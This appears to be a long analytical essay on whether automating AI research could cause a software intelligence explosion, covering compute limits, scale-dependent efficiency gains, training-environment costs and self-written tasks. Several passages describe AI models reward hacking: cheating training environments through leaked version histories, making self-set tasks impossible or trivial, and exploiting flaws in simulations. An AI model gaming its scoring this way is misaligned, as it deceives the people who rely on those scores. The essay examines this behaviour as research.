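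Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Forethought presents these as rough numbers, and the formula makes the outcome look harder to reach than the range for ρ suggests. If efficiency triples every year today and r is 1, a 100,000-fold rise within a year needs a ceiling of about 91,000, or a ρ of about −0.06. If r is 2, a ρ of about −0.11 is enough. Both figures for ρ assume unlimited labor from the first day. Davidson's forecast therefore depends on experiments coming to need less compute, or on ρ being very close to 0.

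### Where the balance lies today

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the formula alone can't establish a ceiling for AI research today, because the ceiling depends on how scarce each input already is. A hypothetical world might have today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary one. Someone there could set both inputs to 1, choose a negative ρ and conclude that unlimited superintelligent labor would speed up progress only about fourfold. Real labs already make progress far more than four times faster than that researcher would. To trust the ceiling in our world, we need a reason to think that adding labor stops helping just above the current level.

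Davidson answered that there is some evidence about the current balance. Labs pay enormous salaries for top researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input alone seems to be holding back progress. Davidson therefore set α at a half.

Greenblatt's other objection is harder to answer. Greenblatt estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while research labor has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two had mattered equally in 2012 and ρ were −0.4, compute would now be so plentiful relative to labor that a sensible lab would spend only about 1 to 2.5 percent of its research budget on compute. But labs spend more on compute than on staff.

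Davidson agreed that this counts strongly against a low ρ for raw compute. But the objection is much weaker if the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. That number has changed little or fallen, so labs would have to keep buying more compute just to avoid running fewer of these experiments.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they looked at how much more of it the companies used per employee.

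With raw compute as the input, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, measured as research compute divided by training compute, and σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

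A simplified example shows how one set of purchases can give both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and a lab buys a hundred times as much research compute per researcher. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed a hundredfold in response to a tenfold change in price, so σ is 2. But suppose the lab's largest models also take a hundred times as much compute as before. An experiment at that scale now costs ten times as much, yet the lab still runs the same number per researcher, so σ is 0 when the calculation uses experiments instead of compute.

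The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. One piece of statistical evidence suggests they do. Adjusting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

However, the data for that version are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but holding it constant fixes the number of large experiments by assumption. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed.

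The finding that the inputs are substitutes is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the results inconclusive. That seems right, so the choice between the two views depends mostly on judgment about how much can be learned from small experiments.

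### Improvements that only pay off at scale

A fixed stock of chips limits the size of the final training run as well as the number of experiments, and some of the best methods work much better in large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of past efficiency gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. By a widely used estimate, better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

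They trained small models with and without the main improvements of that period and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, well below the 21.7 times they got by multiplying the separate savings, because the improvements partly overlap. Even after they added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total gain was less than 100 times.

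Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that save more compute as training runs grow. The LSTM, a network that reads text one step at a time, was the standard design for language models before the Transformer. In the experiments, a Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the size of leading training runs in 2023 gives a 352-fold saving.

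The other large contribution was switching to the Chinchilla balance between model size and amount of training text, which reduced the compute needed at that scale by another factor of 3.7. Improvements that help equally at every scale added a factor of 2.6. All these gains together come to about 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. For a very small training run, the whole decade's progress might come to only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give from better chips over the same period.

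The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, Transformers that use only part of their network for each piece of text. If labs keep training larger models of this kind without inventing anything new, the models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

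Some of the gains that the usual estimates of r attribute to researchers may therefore have come from larger training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes this criticism of existing estimates in general. Tadepalli's value of 1.07 doesn't avoid the problem, because the model behind it is designed to leave out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

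How much of past progress depended on scale is still uncertain. The largest models in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating the LSTM results across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so the comparison may overstate the Transformer's advantage. The experiments are good evidence that this advantage grows with scale, at least over the range tested, but the true figure could be far from 352.

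### How progress could stall

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use a toy model to show what extreme dependence on scale would mean. The usual assumption is that capability C equals algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T, so better methods always help. They replace it with:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here a method helps only if the training run is large enough to use it. Suppose T is 100 and A is 10, so capability is 10 × 100, or 1,000. If AI researchers improve A, capability rises to 5,000 when A is 50 and 10,000 when A is 100. Improving A further, even to a million, adds nothing because capability can't exceed T². Only a larger training run can raise that limit; doubling T to 200, for example, would raise it to 40,000.

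The same model shows how easily someone could mistake past gains from compute for gains from better methods. Suppose methods are already ahead of compute and labs double the size of their training runs every year. Capability then quadruples each year. An analyst using the ordinary formula would attribute half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) to better methods, even if nobody had a new idea. This apparent progress would stop if the labs stopped adding chips.

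Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reply to this argument. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected training runs to keep growing. A lab that expects ten times as much compute next year has little reason to work on getting more out of this year's amount. It also couldn't have tested methods that need far more compute than it had. If the supply of chips stopped growing, or if a lab told its AI researchers to improve themselves on a fixed budget, researchers would look for different methods, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent.

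The record of those academic groups also weakens the reply. Many researchers have had only small budgets since 2012, and the measured gains in small training runs are still under a hundredfold. But academics are far fewer than the AI workforce in an explosion would be, and many of them study the methods that large labs use. The toy model doesn't specify how close today's methods are to the limit. By the time AI can do the research itself, training runs will probably be much larger than today's, and the methods available may be far from making full use of them.

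### Ho's assessment

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI considered both the faster estimates of efficiency growth and the evidence on scale. Ho's best guess was that efficiency grows tenfold a year. That rate makes an explosion look more likely because it raises r, but Ho found it hard to reconcile with how little the models had changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual growth implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar.

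Ho concluded that a few scale-dependent methods and better training data probably explain much of the difference, though the numbers don't clearly support either explanation. Existing models of an explosion ignore the contribution of larger training runs, so they overstate what researchers could achieve without larger runs. Ho came to think a software intelligence explosion was less likely, but didn't rule it out.

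To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to find large improvements that work without bigger training runs. Ho suspects these are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. This presumption is reasonable but not strong, because labs with rapidly growing compute had less need to look.

Ho gave about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, but was more confident that automating research would speed up progress to some degree. Davidson used the same 100,000-fold threshold and gave a range of 10 to 40 percent. Their forecasts for this extreme version are therefore compatible, although Ho leans against an explosion and Davidson defends its plausibility. The evidence in either direction is weak enough that a confident forecast either way would be hard to justify from compute limits alone.

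Ho also pointed out that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods can't easily account for that, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might still make rapid progress by building better training environments.

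## Where will the training data and practice tasks for more capable AI come from?

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text that people wrote, and it can pick up far more this way than any one person knows. But the best prediction is whatever the writer wrote, including the mistakes. If a thousand chess players comment on their games, a model can learn openings from all of them, but a brilliant move that none of them would have considered counts as a bad prediction. Demonstrations have a similar limit. If a lab trains a model to repeat the steps an accountant took to prepare a tax return, it will do the task only as well as the accountant did, even if it copies them perfectly.

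This limit isn't absolute. A physics paper reports the result of an experiment, and predicting that result from the introduction takes more insight than the physicists had when they started. But such passages are a small part of all text, and good text is finite. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPADE* that the supply of training environments is increasingly the bottleneck for further progress in AI agents.

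Reinforcement learning can go beyond human examples because the lab only needs a way to score an answer. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. GRPO, a common method, weights each attempt by taking its score, subtracting the group's average, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 64 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so the model learns a lot from the four successes. If all 64 fail, every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from them.

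A score carries little information, though. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token (a word or part of one), while in reinforcement learning it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a single score, as Toby Ord explains in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Labs therefore want tasks that justify this much computation.

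### Building one training environment

In an essay for Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe how companies make these tasks, based on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them. In one common type, the model has to fix a software bug.

The builder first chooses work that is valuable and easy to score. Mathematics and coding came first for this reason, and tasks based on office work, such as updating customer records, are now growing quickly. To make a bug-fixing task, the builder can take a project's code from just before a programmer fixed a bug. Heavy users of AI can be better than AI researchers at choosing tasks, because they know what current models can almost do.

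Next, the builder makes the simulation by packaging the old version of the project with an operating system and the tools a programmer would use. This is fairly cheap, so coding simulations often contain just one task. For office work, the builder may have to copy a whole spreadsheet program or a website such as Airbnb, but can then set hundreds of tasks in it. One lab researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to hastily make buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

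The scoring program for the bug fix runs the project's own tests. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. This scoring is automatic but crude, because a poorly written fix that will cause trouble later scores as well as a good one. For other tasks, the program may compare a spreadsheet with a reference solution, or a second language model may grade the work against a list of criteria.

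Then the builder has to check that the model can't get a high score by cheating, such as by looking up the answer online or finding the programmer's original fix in the project's version history. The interviewees consistently called resistance to such tricks the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that it takes many rounds of checking. Many environments fail this test. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through version histories. CMLKevin and Sun are seeking funding to audit such environments, so they benefit if the problem looks serious.

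Finally, the builder sets the difficulty. Several interviewees wanted models to pass a new task at least 2 to 3 percent of the time. At a 2 percent pass rate, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one success. At 0.1 percent, the chance is only 6 percent, so most batches would be wasted. A task that no model ever passes may also be impossible, unless someone other than the builder has solved it without seeing the answer.

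### What the tasks cost, and why they wear out

The interviewees told Barber and Denain that a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

Training on a task can cost more than making it. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed that a model would soon make 64 attempts at a task, producing 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 each time a lab trains on the task, or $2,400 if it uses the task five times. They predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, since a bad task wastes the compute spent on it. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks. The usual prices Barber and Denain heard were still somewhat lower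 than predicted.

The total number of tasks is harder to establish. Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the year from September 2025, according to press reports that Barber and Denain cite. If $1 billion went entirely on tasks at $2,000 each, it would buy half a million. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was much larger, at about $19 billion.

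Data companies have grown quickly because of this demand. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor, which hires experts to train AI, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of that $614 million came from companies that build foundation models. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data firms, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), though that figure covers more than training environments.

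Labs also buy records of people at work. A complete record of someone doing a job can sell for around 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) in China, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the country's data companies. Labs there have started to measure what each purchase adds to a model and have blacklisted some suppliers after finding their data disorganized.

All this material becomes less useful as models improve. Once a model passes a task about 70 percent of the time, a lab may discard the task and move on to harder ones. A stronger model may also find a way to cheat that weaker models missed, so the builder has to recheck old scoring rules.

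The replacements tend to be longer, and longer tasks take more expert time. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys who train models. At that rate, having one attorney solve a two-hour task to prove that it's possible costs $800. The same check costs about $67,000 for a task that takes a working month. If people have to keep making the tasks, human work per task grows along with AI's time horizon, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration needs that work to shrink. Clever design can avoid some of the work, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one.

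### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of this algorithmic progress comes from better data.

Millidge's clearest example is a comparison of two open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, but performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests people use to judge models. Labs also pay doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers. When Millidge wrote, two data companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year.

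The comparison is confounded because Qwen3 also trained on more data and so used more compute. Millidge admits that the case is "theoretically just vibes" and proposes a better test, in which a lab could train an older and a newer design on both older and newer data, with the same compute each time, to see whether the newer design or the newer data helps more.

In small training runs, this test supports Millidge's view. Between 2019 and 2025, better public collections of text cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score about 12-fold, while better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. But training runs at leading labs are far larger. Large models may gain less from careful filtering, and many design improvements matter mainly because they make large training runs possible.

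Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute most of the measured gains to methods that work better in larger training runs. But they judged models by how well they predict text and did not test better data, so their experiments can't show how much better data contributed. Both explanations could be largely right.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI raises the stronger objection that efficiency still grows very fast in some estimates meant to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on the output of better models. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work suggesting that most improved methods let a model learn more from the same text. If so, a shortage of data need not stop progress.

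If Millidge is right, the effect on a software intelligence explosion depends on where the better data comes from. Automated AI researchers could take over filtering existing text, since they can train small models on different selections and compare the results. Progress could be very fast for a while, but the gains from choosing better parts of the same internet are limited.

Another source is the output of stronger models. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of the older BERT and took only 3 percent of the compute to train, but required training BERT first. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three nearly matching estimates of algorithmic progress measure different things. Two concern the cost of training a model. The third concerns the cost of running one, and the essay attributes that gain mostly to this kind of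 copying. Copying from a better model makes existing abilities cheaper, which lets a lab run more AI researchers, but it doesn't by itself make them smarter than the model they were copied from.

New material from human experts is the hardest to replace. Doubling efficiency lets a data center run twice as many AI workers, but it doesn't increase the number of surgeons willing to explain their decisions. Suppose r is 1.2 when we count every source of progress, and a third of past gains came from material that only people could supply. If AI researchers can repeat only the other two-thirds, r falls to 0.8, and progress slows down instead of accelerating.

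Millidge came to expect somewhat slower progress for this reason. Having experts cover every human skill would be very slow and expensive, and the need for it suggests that current models lack some basic ability to learn. But Millidge also saw signs in 2025 that better algorithms were starting to contribute more, particularly in reinforcement learning.

### Can AI write its own tasks?

AI might be able to do the experts' work too, and researchers have tried this in several ways. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of them. In Absolute Zero, one model invents problems and then learns by solving them. In SSR, a model puts bugs into software and then practices removing them. SSR has the advantage of starting from a working program, so a solution is known to exist.

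Useful problems are hard to invent. According to another survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a generated task has to be solvable, different from the others and suited to the model's current ability. A model that writes its own tasks can exploit its reward by making them impossible if it is rewarded for stumping itself, or trivial if it is rewarded for success.

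SPADE, the system that Liu and colleagues built, deals with this by using hints. One model writes a complete training environment as a computer program, together with a hint. The same model then attempts the task with and without the hint, and the difference between the two results is its reward for writing the task. With some made-up success rates, the rewards look like this:

| Task | Success without the hint | Success with the hint | Reward for writing it |
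|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 98% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Just out of reach | 20% | 75% | 0.55 |

The model keeps learning, so a task that was just out of reach soon becomes easy and earns little reward. The model then has to write a harder one. Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way. Across eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning, it averaged 5.3 points more than the best model trained on a fixed set of environments. On two tests of using software tools, the method added 5.7 and 13.9 points.

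These gains are real but modest. Liu and colleagues found that the model needed documents from a large collection of text as raw material, as well as a memory of the environments it had already written. They argue that a model without outside material can't set challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors.

In another experiment, *Tool-R0* (2026), small models improved quickly at first, usually peaked around the third round, and then stalled or got slightly worse. *R-Diverse* (2026) suggests one reason is that the new problems can lack variety. They may look different but require the same few skills, and a model may return to old types of problem after a few rounds because the program checks for variety only within the current batch.

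Size seems to help. The 3-billion-parameter model in *Tool-R0* kept improving through all five rounds, so leading models, which are far larger, may keep improving for much longer. But five rounds is a short test, and none of these experiments shows a leading model teaching itself something that no other model could do.

AI-written tasks would also save less money than their price suggests. If a human-made task costs $1,000 and the compute to train on it costs $2,400, getting the task for free saves less than a third of the total. If the free task is worse, the lab could easily lose more than that $1,000 in wasted compute. A software intelligence explosion needs AI to write tasks mainly because there are too few people to write them as fast as it would require.

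Checking the AI's work is probably the main constraint. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best where the feedback is most reliable. It ranks formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. Without outside feedback, language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. So AI can probably supply much of its own practice in programming, where running the code shows whether it works. It would have much more trouble writing a useful task about comforting a grieving customer, because it would also have to judge the result itself.

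### Narrow and broad capabilities

So AI might get much better at AI research without getting much better at most other work. For example, an AI that is very bad at managing a construction project can still design an excellent training method. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help find better algorithms "narrow capabilities" and those that are valuable in the wider economy "broad capabilities". Only the narrow ones feed back into AI progress.

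Algorithmic efficiency can therefore accelerate while broad capabilities do not. Let G be the percentage by which the rate of improvement in efficiency rises when efficiency itself rises by 1 percent, counting all the effects of better narrow capabilities. Efficiency accelerates if G is above 1. Let s be the percentage change in how strongly efficiency affects broad capabilities, again for a 1 percent rise in efficiency. Broad capabilities accelerate only if:

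G + s > 1

Suppose G is 1.2 and s is −0.3. Each doubling of efficiency then raises its own growth rate by about 15 percent. But it also weakens its effect on broad capabilities by about 19 percent, so they grow 7 percent more slowly than before. A lack of data could make s negative. For example, better training methods won't do much for an AI's skill at negotiation if the lab has no good way to let it practice.

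Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would probably include many parts of mathematics and programming, which are also easy to check, and might eventually spread to other work.

Mathematics shows how far AI can go when its work can be checked automatically. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The model had no human-written proof to imitate, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction was completely new.

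The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on more varied work, using real paid freelance projects. It measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

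AI still falls short of a professional on most of these freelance projects, even as it settles mathematical problems that defeated experts. That fits the idea that abilities advance furthest where work is easy to check. But the rise in scores from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year counts against the view that AI progress is confined to narrow, checkable tasks. The scores don't show whether general skill carried over to freelance work or labs trained on many similar projects. The difference matters for how far the rise can continue into work that nobody has turned into a training environment.

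The narrow loop could also fade on its own. AI is likely to help more with parts of AI development that are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, than with parts that take a lot of resources to test, such as new designs. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the compute in training, and AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls only to 50.5 percent of its original level, so efficiency doesn't quite double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", which fade unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

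Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, doubts that AI research is narrow enough for the loop to run well. Agents are already good at lowering a single measure of error, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. In Lambert's view, the best researchers make many ideas work together, and over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially in doing so without damaging other skills. If Lambert is right, AI research depends on broad judgment, and a shortage of good practice tasks would slow the loop as well as its effects on the economy.

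This seems to describe current agents well, but it is less convincing as a permanent limit. A lab can score an AI researcher on twenty measures at once and learn within months whether a new model is better. Few other professions provide so much feedback so quickly.

### Skills with slow feedback

Some skills take years to test. A doctor who designs a cancer treatment may wait five years to find out whether it extends patients' lives, and a city that changes how its schools teach reading may wait even longer.

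Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to tasks with slow results because it goes in rounds, and each round builds on the results of the one before. Suppose a skill takes 200 rounds of practice. If each result takes an hour, the AI can finish in just over a week. If each takes a month, it needs almost 17 years. Running a thousand trials at once provides more information per round but doesn't shorten the wait for results.

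A faster simulation can help if its builders understand the subject well enough. Erdil and colleagues expect future tasks to include running mock online stores, where an AI could run a year of business in an afternoon. But the simulated customers would respond to a price rise the way the builders assumed real customers would. An AI could become very good at running the mock store by exploiting mistakes in those assumptions, and then do badly with real customers.

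Old records are another substitute. A lab could hide the results of past drug trials from a model and reward it for predicting them. This gives immediate feedback on events that took years, but past trials are limited in number and cover only treatments that somebody thought worth testing. A model that predicts them well might still be wrong about a new kind of drug.

AI systems in everyday use will also produce new evidence. If ten thousand companies take advice from the same AI, its developer could learn more about management in two years than any consultant does in a career. Cunningham and colleagues include a similar loop, in which AI increases economic activity, the activity generates data, and the data improves AI. This loop would move at the pace of business activity, which is much slower than computation.

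People manage with little feedback of this kind. A good surgeon doesn't need 64 attempts at the same operation, and a head of government handles perhaps one or two major crises. They rely on general understanding, other people's experience and an ability to learn from a few cases. An AI that learned as efficiently would need far fewer slow trials. Finding out how to build one is an AI research problem, and experiments in that field take hours or months rather than years.

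Slow trials are therefore more likely to delay particular abilities than to prevent a software intelligence explosion. They have the most effect on when AI reaches full superintelligence, which must include ability in medicine and government. Even if an AI could design its own successors in a week, testing its cancer drug might still take years.

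## What happens while people still do part of the research?

AI already does some parts of AI research well, such as writing and debugging code, but people are still better at others, such as choosing what to study. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI becomes able to do 80 days' worth of the work instantly. The rest still takes 20 days, so the project goes five times as fast, which is the most that speeding up AI's 80 percent can achieve. If AI does its part only ten times faster, the project takes 28 days and goes 3.6 times as fast.

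To speed up research more than fivefold, AI has to take over some of the 20 days of work that people still do. Halving the human share doubles the maximum speedup, which is 10 times when AI does 90 percent of the work, 20 times at 95 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. Automating the first half of research can therefore at most double its speed, and most of the possible gain comes when automation is nearly complete.

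This arithmetic assumes that the mix of work can't change, but a lab can often use plentiful work in place of scarce work. If an experienced researcher has no time to pick the best of ten designs, agents can build all ten and compare them. An elasticity of substitution, this time between research tasks, measures how well one task can replace another, and the limit rises steeply with it. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the Jones equation), presents a general model of this kind. In it, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

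### Tadepalli's two conditions

The Jones equation treats research labor as a single quantity. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the model he published in October 2026 separates two kinds of progress.

In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. An AI gains capability when it learns to supervise a large training run, for example. Writing better code with the same compute counts as a gain in efficiency, because the model treats better work within a task as equivalent to more work.

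Suppose a lab has L people and enough AI to do the work of X people. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and people do the rest. If the lab divides the work sensibly, its research output R is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. (If AI labor is too scarce to cover its share of the tasks, people help with those too, and output is simply L + X.) With σ at 0.61, the formula gives these outputs, as multiples of what the people would produce alone:

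| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce 100 times the human one | 200 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 32 | 40 | 62 |
| 95% | 91 | 164 | About 2,200 |
| 99% | 101 | 200 | About 134,000 |

Doubling the AI workforce adds only 3 percent to output when AI does half of the research, but nearly doubles output when AI does 99 percent. In the first case, the half that people still do limits the total. But with 100 AI workers per person, automating the last 1 percent would add almost nothing, because the lab already makes full use of all its workers.

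An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Efficiency returns measure how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, much like r. Capability returns measure how many times the limit in the last column doubles over the same doubling of research. Both returns must be above 1, and the lower one determines how progress behaves in the long run.

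If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, the tasks people still do end up taking nearly all of the research time. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If only capability improves quickly, a fixed AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they are the only source of additional AI researchers when the stock of chips is fixed.

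In this model, people always do some of the tasks, but progress can still explode if their share falls fast enough, for example from 20 percent to 2 percent to 0.2 percent. The fivefold limit applies to a lab that automates 80 percent of the tasks and stops there. If the lab goes on to automate 98 percent, the limit is much higher.

### From time horizons to a share of research

Nobody outside the labs can look up what share of AI research AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share is growing.

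The method first assumes that a model with a ten-hour time horizon can do every task that takes a person up to ten hours, and none that takes longer. AI's share of research is then the fraction of working hours spent on tasks shorter than its horizon. To calculate how that fraction grows, Tadepalli needs to know how many hours people spend on tasks of each length.

For this he uses 96 tasks from METR's test that skilled people completed while being timed. Task lengths above four hours roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. The fitted exponent is 1.31, so that fraction is 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60 percent. If people still do 20 percent of the research, one doubling of the horizon reduces their share to 8 percent and another to about 3 percent.

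METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and ignores the rest, because a software intelligence explosion can't rely on more training compute. Multiplying 1.93 by 0.46 and by 1.31 gives the rate at which the human share shrinks, about 1.16 a year. Research staff grew at 0.86 a year, so the ratio of the two rates is 1.35. Dividing that by 1 − σ, which is 0.39, allows for substitution between tasks and gives capability returns of about 3.45.

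The 60 percent estimate is the weakest part of this argument. The fit uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Some of the tasks had an eight-hour limit, and Tadepalli left out METR's longest tasks because their lengths were mostly guesses. The data therefore include nothing as long as a three-month research project. If real research contains more projects of that length, each doubling of the horizon automates less of it. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers the exponent to 0.52, and each doubling then automates only 30 percent of what remains. Capability returns would still be about 1.4, but they would fall to about 0.5 if tasks also couldn't replace one another at all.

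Efficiency returns are lower, at 1.07. Half of the estimate is based on inference compute. The amount needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen 3.2-fold a year. The other half averages three estimates based on training. One of them counts only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to work equally well at every scale, which amount to 9 percent a year. Efficiency returns would be about 1.4 using the inference figure alone, and about 0.1 using only the improvements that don't depend on scale.

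### Why 49 percent is not a probability

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the inputs.

| | Central estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | | 49% |

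In 37 percent of the simulations, only capability improved fast enough. In 7 percent only efficiency did, and in another 7 percent neither did.

Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates, and different ranges would give a different percentage. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development, which may be a poor guide to research done mostly by AI.

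The model leaves out training compute and experiment compute, so its AI researchers never have to wait for chips to test an idea. This makes an explosion too easy. But the model may also make one too hard, because an AI with far better research judgment than any person counts only as a more efficient worker on the same tasks.

A more robust result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations. If that is right, the work people still do may not be the tightest constraint, even before AI does all of the research. But this depends on the fit to METR's tasks, and the human part would matter more if research had a longer tail of difficult tasks.

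### Bursts that fade

Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run. Even if they aren't met, progress can speed up for a while as AI quickly improves the parts of the work it is good at, until the other parts limit the pace.

The growth spurts mentioned earlier, in which AI improves only one of two necessary training processes, work this way. Cunningham and colleagues relate overall efficiency A to the efficiencies of the two processes:

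1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two processes start out equally efficient and AI keeps doubling A₂. The first doubling raises overall efficiency by 33 percent, the second by 20 percent, the third by 11 percent and the fourth by 6 percent. Someone who saw only the first doubling could easily mistake that gain for the start of an explosion.

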